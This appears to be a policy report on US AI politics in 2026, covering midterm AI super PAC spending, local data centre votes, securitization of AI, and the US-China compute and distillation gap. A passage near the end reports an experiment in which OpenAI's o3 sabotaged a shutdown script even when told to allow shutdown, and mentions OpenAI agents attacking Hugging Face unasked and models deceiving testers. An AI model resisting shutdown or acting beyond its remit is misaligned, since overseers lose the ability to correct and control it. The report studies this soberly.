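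These totals leave out most of what technology billionaires spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Musk spent more than $445 million. Donors on that scale have many interests besides AI, so not all of this money should be counted as spending against AI regulation.

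The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. Since his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, the attack money probably doesn't explain his defeat. It could still frighten other legislators considering AI bills, who may notice the spending against Bores more than the spending for him. Sledge compares the AI groups to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily to punish candidates who opposed the regulations it wanted.

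Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. The group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

One of those races was for the Senate in South Carolina, where Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 supporting Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina, who also lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Another group that wants stricter rules, Guardrails Alliance, spent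 more than $1 million opposing Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who was also defeated.

Some of the winning candidates backed by Leading the Future may not act as its donors would like. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Public First can be more confident about incoming House members Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

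### How much AI moved votes

AI mattered more to voters in November than earlier polls that year had suggested. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

But voters could name several major factors, and nearly nine in ten named the cost of living, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. They were also angry about the war with Iran and about corruption. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against Republicans. He wants Congress to act on AI, so he has no obvious motive to understate its role.

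CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed data centres supported Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby, but this did not stop them from voting overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates.

Sherrod Brown focused his successful Senate campaign in Ohio on opposition to data centres. Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina that year, so he might have won without the issue. The candidates on any list of winners who campaigned against technology companies might likewise have won without doing so.

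The results can still affect Congress if legislators believe that the issue of AI changed votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. That would be a significant change, but Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group and has a reason to encourage that belief.

### The arithmetic of the new Congress

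National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) reported early results that gave Democrats at least 54 Senate seats, including independents who caucus with them, and apparently more than 250 House seats. The Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi were still uncalled. Wiblin later put the totals at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. The table uses 56 and 250, on the assumption that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

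| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed | Share of Republicans in that chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None, with 32 Democrats to spare | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 4 of 44 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 of 44 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 40 of 185 | 22% |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible. Wiblin names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have led efforts to act on AI. But overriding a veto would require one in four Republican senators and more than one in five Republican representatives to vote against their own president. Each Democrat who defects would have to be replaced by another Republican. One possible defector is Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm and stresses "preserving American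 innovation and competitiveness".

Democrats can take some actions that the president cannot veto. As the majority, they will run the committees, so they can question company executives under oath and demand documents about training runs and safety tests. They can also refuse to confirm officials. An AI measure attached to the annual defence bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, but vetoing it would be politically harder because the president would have to reject the whole bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

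Wiblin thinks some measures could win enough Republicans to override a veto, such as stopping chip smuggling or making companies protect model weights from Chinese theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports. He does not see a supermajority for rules strong enough to slow AI development, and guesses that getting one would take another event at least as shocking as the July attack on Hugging Face. His pessimism is more believable because he wants a slowdown.

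### Data centres and local votes

Opponents of data centres had much more success on the same day. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects.

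Ohio had about half of the ballot measures on data centres. Its cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned the centres with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The headline overstates the results, because many other measures only limit a site's size or power use, or delay approvals for a period such as 180 days. State law also protects many projects that already have approval.

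These votes were about local costs. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Capital B (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on. A campaign group claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the spending helped the industry very little where residents expected to pay for the project themselves and could vote on it directly. The results were also not subject to a filibuster or to a veto by a governor or president.

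The measures restrict compute, but not enough to stop frontier training. Caps in the Midwest are typically 25 megawatts. An Nvidia H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 of them. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 40 per cent of that speed the site would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days. A company could therefore train a model above the Sanders–Casar threshold at a site that obeys the local cap, and it can build larger sites in towns without a cap.

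At House hearings in January 2026, Republicans used the China argument in favour of data centres. Andy Barr of Kentucky wanted more coal power for them so that the United States could keep pace with China, and Jake Ellzey of Texas said that investing in energy for them would keep the country competitive. The argument is weaker in a town of a few thousand people, because refusing one data centre hardly affects the national supply of compute, while residents expect the data centre to raise their bills. Dan Cassino, who runs Fairleigh Dickinson University's poll, told Mollenkamp that the story of a race with China might make data centres "more palatable" to Republicans. But he said Americans had already been asked to accept higher energy prices in return for national security because of the war with Iran, and "voters by and large aren't buying that".

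## Why national-security arguments tend to prevail over safety arguments

Residents of a small town can refuse a data centre without worrying much about China, but many federal officials work on the rivalry with China every day. Federal officials also already have laws, budgets and agencies to act on a security argument. People who argue from safety usually have to ask Congress to create the equivalents for safety.

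### Securitization theory

International-relations scholars use "securitization" for the process by which an ordinary subject becomes a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, security is a status that people give to issues, and they may give it to a small danger or withhold it from a large one. The process starts when a speaker with authority presents something as a threat to the survival of a nation or something else people value. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), calls this a "securitizing move". The move succeeds only if the relevant audience believes the threat is real and tolerates measures that normal politics would not allow.

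Terrorism is the usual example of a security threat that draws a stronger response than a deadlier safety problem. Between 1994 and 2004 it killed about 5,300 people a year worldwide, while road accidents killed about 150,000 a year in 56 countries alone. Governments fought wars and expanded surveillance because of terrorism, but dealt with road deaths through ordinary traffic law.

With AI, two groups of speakers are competing to define the threat.

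| Element | National-security version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Presidents, defence officials, heads of AI companies | AI researchers, some legislators, heads of AI companies |
| Threat | China gaining lasting dominance through AI | AI that escapes control or helps someone cause a catastrophe |
| What needs protecting | The United States and its allies | Everyone |
| Main audience | Congress and the security agencies | Congress, the public, other governments |
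| Exceptional measures so far | Export controls on chips; an order to suspend a model | No federal pause or licence |

Company heads make both safety and national-security arguments. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) analyses a newspaper article in which Sam Altman warned that if China led in AI, it would build new cyberweapons and force foreign companies to share user data. She points out that his "we" means both Altman and the United States, so a threat to one sounds like a threat to the other.

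AI only partly meets the theory's test for a security issue. The chip controls that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022 were unusual because they also restricted companies in other countries. But the government has not taken over AI laboratories or made their research secret the way it did with nuclear weapons.

Official documents also point to something milder than an emergency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) scored pairs of words by how often they occur within 15 words of each other in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance would predict) to 1 (always). In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with the engineering terms "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated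 with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that American policy treats AI as a set of risks to manage in sectors such as finance, education and employment. However, their American texts include Biden's executive order, which discussed jobs and civil rights at length, so the result may not describe Washington in 2026.

Some later scholars look for securitization in the routine work of agencies as well as in emergencies. This approach fits American AI policy better, because security officials have gained influence over AI mostly through export licences, procurement and testing.

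### Where the advantage comes from

The government can often take security measures under existing law, while safety proposals usually need new legislation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. By then, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on compulsory testing had been waiting in the Senate for nine months. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe the department's demand as so vague that nobody could tell whether it covered the models, their use or both. They say it was reportedly made because researchers at Amazon had got round the models' safeguards. Anthropic's own model Claude wrote most of that part of the article, so these details need some caution, although the Congressional Research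 Service also mentions the suspension.

Defence projects also get funding more easily. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But justifying a project on security grounds doesn't guarantee new funding. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it.

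Security measures have an easier route through Congress because they can be included in the annual defence bill that the armed services committees produce, which has passed every year for more than six decades. Congress used the bill for 2019 to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The defence bill that Trump vetoed in December 2020 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organised federal AI research. When Congress overrode the veto, the act became law with the rest of the bill.

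Both parties also agree that China is a problem, and they agree on few other subjects. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The large climate law of August 2022 passed without a single Republican vote, so Werner exaggerates in saying that only tough talk about China made climate spending possible. But less than two weeks before the Senate passed that law, 17 Republican senators voted for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories and which its supporters presented as an answer to China. The climate law also raised taxes, so China was not the only difference between the two.

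Security arguments also benefit from having an identifiable adversary. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool for espionage against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Dodge and Hochberg report that about four of the intrusions succeeded. In such a case, officials know whom to blame and can propose sanctions, prosecutions or better defences. Loss of control has no foreign culprit, and the obvious remedy is to restrict American companies, which have customers, employees and lobbyists.

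*High vs. Low AGI* argues instead that abstract threats meet little resistance because nobody has direct experience that contradicts them. That may help explain why fears about China spread, but it can't explain why they beat fears about losing control of AI, which are at least as abstract.

Finally, outsiders cannot contest classified evidence. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is public, so anyone can attack it, as Hooker and Newsom both did. The NSA, however, uses secret tests to set the level of hacking skill for Executive Order 14409. Under the White House text, agencies will share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a published test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass or fail it. But a researcher who suspects the level is too high has no way to prove it.

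### The companies that promoted the story of a race

The security argument also has wealthy supporters, who used it well before the current debate about frontier AI. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces it through earlier disputes over competition and privacy. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone suggested splitting up Facebook. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google claimed that antitrust bills in the House would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar claim. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

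Companies later used the same argument to ask for government support. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes this change from resisting regulation to seeking industrial policy. OpenAI did both in its 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, which cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's submission, which also linked national security to open markets, and argues that equating AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible" case against regulation.

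Some of the campaigning targeted the public. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent over $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Newsom vetoed the bill, but did not mention China.

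These records show that companies used the argument repeatedly, against very different laws and usually where they stood to gain, but not how much difference it made. Responsible Statecraft reports Marc Andreessen saying that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their tone when he brings up China. It also reports Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, saying that Republicans would not support meaningful AI regulation, in order to keep America's technological lead. Both remarks suggest that the argument works on some people, but Andreessen is judging his own persuasiveness, and Scalise might have opposed regulation anyway. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, infers that lobbyists talk about China because it works, which is plausible, though they could be mistaken about its effect.

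It is even harder to know whether the speakers believe what they say. The most damaging evidence concerns Altman, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence officials could check such a claim better than most people, but this is one person's judgment.

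Other evidence suggests that Altman and Amodei are sincere. Werner finds a belief that the winner of AI takes everything in the early writings of both men. Amodei's views did change. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes his 2017 warning that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He may have changed his mind because Chinese developers improved, or because Anthropic now had a position to defend. His support for chip controls doesn't show which, because the controls cost Anthropic little and hold back its rivals. Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop selling to Chinese-controlled companies is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up revenue.

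The investigators have their own views. AI Now has long campaigned against the power of large technology companies, and Responsible Statecraft favours a less military foreign policy. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two research centres that helped shape Biden's chip controls, as the article discloses. The documents are still genuine, but a writer sympathetic to the companies would probably have said more about China's own conduct. American fears grew after the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the companies amplified a concern that already had some basis.

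Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could be dangerous, as could the race itself, and listed cutting corners on safety among the likely results. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive, lasting superiority a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it may make it come true. Whether it is a fiction depends on what China is doing, which the next section examines.

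### How official language changed

Government language about AI changed quickly in 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about "AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". The danger he did warn about, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, was that "hostile foreign adversaries" would turn AI into a weapon.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the speech. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The complaint was odd, since the administration often cited security to justify its own policies, but it shows that the new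 name was not simply a victory for the security agencies.

The institutes' work changed less than their names. CAISI kept testing for cyber and biological dangers and added evaluations of Chinese models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The British institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI. American and British researchers could therefore continue much of the same safety work, as long as they described it as security work.

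In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan aimed to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the armed forces. It also called for research into interpreting and controlling AI systems. Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that month said the plan's opening made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

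Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 brought testing back, but as a cybersecurity measure. Trump had called off the first signing hours before the ceremony, according to The Washington Times (2026), and quietly signed the revised version less than two weeks later.

Under the signed order, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is skilled enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to let the partners repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Elsewhere, the White House text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that may need such help.

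The order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence, so officials cannot use that section to create one. A later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export-control law, when it made its demand to Anthropic the same month. For a company that has to withdraw a model, such a demand differs little in practice from being refused a licence, except that a licensing law would normally set out criteria and a way to appeal.

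The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme may also miss important models if a major developer declines to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the problems. It adds that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give spies an attractive target.

### The evidence against dominance

The United States does not always put national security first, as its decisions to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China show. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there, but by August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In October, Phenomenal World (2025) concluded that the consensus in Washington for putting security ahead of selling key technology to rivals was breaking down. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the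 more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

Supporters of these sales also claimed to be defending American power. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a country should guard its best technology if winning the race means military superiority, but sell it as widely as possible if winning means economic supremacy. So Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls, and Nvidia, which wants looser ones, can both say that their policy would beat China.

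The chip sales are therefore good evidence that commercial interests can defeat the more cautious security officials, but poor evidence that safety arguments can, because they played very little part in the dispute.

Some hawks think the administration cares too little about China. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the AI Action Plan mentions the country only twice and that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 treats it mainly as an economic challenger. OpenAI's advice on the plan mentioned China at least fifteen times as often as the plan did. But counting mentions understates the plan's attention to China, because the plan also refers to adversaries and has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

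The government has also sometimes rejected the argument outright. As the AI Now Institute points out, Biden's 2021 order on competition said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of American monopolies. China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own technology companies at the time, which made the lobbyists' argument harder to believe.

The claim that security arguments prevail is best supported in the federal government, particularly as a claim about which arguments people use there. Almost every successful federal measure on advanced AI since 2022 has had a security justification, including Biden's reporting rule. California and New York passed their laws on advanced AI mainly to increase transparency and prevent catastrophes. States don't equip armed forces or conduct foreign policy, so their legislators have less reason to judge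 an AI bill by its effect on China.

### When the model itself is the threat

Safety and national-security arguments have grown closer as models have become better at hacking. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old, though reviewers had checked only about 198 by hand. Such a model worries both people who fear Chinese spies and people who fear that AI will act on its own, and both groups want it tested before release and its weights protected from theft.

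They still disagree about what to do with the results. Dodge and Hochberg write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one", which makes a frightening test result a reason to build faster. Yet they take the evidence about loss of control seriously, and cite an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and still interfered in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg accept that such models may need to be treated as agents in their own right, but they reject arms control because they expect China to cheat. A hawk who is convinced that AI is dangerous may therefore still not vote to slow down, unless the hawk also believes that China would have to slow down.

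The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another difference between national-security and safety arguments. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prosecute anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but OpenAI's agents attacked without being asked, so it is not obvious whom a prosecutor would charge. The order's tests also measure only hacking skill, so the order would not cover a model that deceived its testers but was mediocre at hacking.

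Security agencies have their own reasons to want evidence that the AI systems they use can be controlled. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that accepting weaker limits on risk because of an arms race harms national security. A weapon or intelligence system that does not do what its operators intend endangers them, whoever is ahead in the race. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security that requires the systems these agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", the Congressional Research Service reports. The requirement does not apply to the models that companies sell to everyone else.

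## The argument that slowing down hands the lead to China

At its strongest, the China argument has five premises:

1. China is trying to build the same systems as the United States, including superintelligence.
2. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones.
3. They would not slow down if the Americans did.
4. Whoever leads when AI becomes powerful enough will keep a lasting advantage.
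5. Losing the lead would be worse than the added risk of going fast.

David Sacks made this argument as Trump's chief AI adviser. In 2025 he said that winning the race meant the United States would "continue to be the dominant power in the world", as Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports. Separately, he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

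Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a fuller case. Anthropic fears that powerful AI could replace the people dictatorships have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. It wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls and stopping distillation. By the same reasoning, Amodei's September essay argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, whereas Sacks's version of the argument leaves room for hardly any delay.

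Nobody seems to know how big a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to regulate.

### Whether China wants the same thing

US intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment concluded that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. But a government can want to lead in AI without trying to build superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies the two countries' goals. American companies use private money to build larger and more sophisticated models, while Chinese policymakers put more weight on low costs and a self-reliant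 chip industry. China leads in physical AI, such as robots.

By Anthropic's own account, China's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to getting AI into the economy and the state. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in AGI, but that is a tentative reading of one document.

Some Chinese companies have aims closer to OpenAI's. DeepSeek is working towards AGI, though it came to the idea late. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said the company had been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis until ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a better bet. If that is right, American developers helped to create a competitor that they now cite as a reason not to slow down.

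The two countries also disagree about how civilian these companies are. The Cairo Review wrote in 2025 that China's leading developers had little or no connection with its armed forces. That claim is harder to defend now, because the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, and Anthropic says the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

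There is therefore little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on such a race. A Chinese company trying to sell a cheap coding tool could still produce a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Since 2023 the average has been seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison uses release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that this understates the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't be sure of the correction.

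Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking skill alone. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This measure is narrower than Epoch's, but it matters more for some dangers because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

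CAISI tested the same DeepSeek model on hacking, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and found it level with GPT-5, or about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found the gap widening, while the ranking company Artificial Analysis found it steady. AISI, which looked only at hacking, found it narrowing. The samples of models are too small to justify much confidence in any of these trends.

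A single release can also change how large the gap looks. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi had always been further behind on hacking, where American and British testers found it "significantly below" the newest models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, although a change in the index's method had widened the gap somewhat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

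All these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The argument about overtaking depends on the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast and much less certain.

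### Catching up and overtaking

For three years, Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones without passing them. On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The most likely reason is that Chinese developers have less compute. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

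Epoch AI's essay considers three ways a company with a tenth of its rival's compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, or training on the rival's models. Only the first could put the company ahead, and it also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas at scale. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later years.

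Qian answers several claims that China has other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without chips. Chinese makes up about 1.1 per cent of the web, so developers in both countries train on much the same text. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

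Some Chinese executives also doubt that they can win by copying their competitors. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons included fear of the White House and a concern that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

### What Chinese developers gain from American models

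American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods. Distillation lets a competitor skip much of that computation. In a small-scale example from Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

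A company can legitimately distil its own model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for extraction without permission. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting over 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months.

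These numbers show effort but not how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the campaigns in Anthropic's first report had a very mixed effect. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that copying is unlikely to explain most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish over 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. However, Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found Chinese papers describing deliberate efforts to copy step-by-step reasoning, and some of the papers include methods for avoiding detection.

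Epoch AI guesses that distillation helps a company as much as having several times its compute would, but probably less than ten times. Distillation works less well for smaller models. A distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for the original, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. A company that wants its model to reason well on unfamiliar tasks probably still has to do some of the expensive training itself.

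### If America used less compute

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It started with an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

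Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling buys the same time, each is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. For a compute ratio *R*:

lead from compute ≈ 3.25 × log₂ *R* months

Halving American compute reduces the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 16 to 8 and shortens the American lead from 13 months to 9.75, a reduction of a quarter. How much of that lead remains after Chinese developers copy American models through distillation depends on whether copying recovers a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the gap.

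| American compute | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Quartered | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The fixed share is more plausible, because a copier gains little from a model barely better than its own. The lead would also shrink gradually, since a cap on compute does not make existing models worse.

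The value of 3.25 months is consistent with the growth rates used in the earlier threshold calculations. If the compute in the largest runs grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a developer needs 13.4 months to make up a 16-fold difference, or about 3.35 months per doubling. The agreement may be partly luck, but it shows that the rule assumes Chinese compute and methods will both keep improving at about the world's usual pace.

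Recursive self-improvement could invalidate the rule. Once AI systems do most AI research, more chips give a company more researchers as well as bigger training runs. Each doubling of compute might then add much more than three months to its lead, and halving compute would lose far more of that lead. The effect would also depend on which compute the law restricted. A cap on research compute would reduce the lead more than a cap on total compute if companies could meet the latter by serving fewer customers.

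The 16-fold ratio could also mislead, because several American companies share the American total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China, starting in 2026, gathers 10 per cent of the world's AI compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. That is a ratio of only 1.5 to 2, which by the same formula gives a lead of two to three months. AI Futures Project still expected America to win, but halving the leading American company's compute would wipe out its advantage.

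### If America delayed releases

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies keep developing models but delays their release. Suppose copying and other ways of following American labs speed Chinese labs up by six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six. Chinese labs would then go about six months without new American models to learn from. The gap between the models on sale may shrink at first, but the gap between each country's best models, including unreleased ones, should hold steady or even grow.

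Distillation is not the only way Chinese labs benefit from following American ones. They can buy training data for a fraction of the price a few months after American companies have paid to develop it, and they can read about which methods worked. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that followers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in all, and concludes that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down on its own than many people expect.

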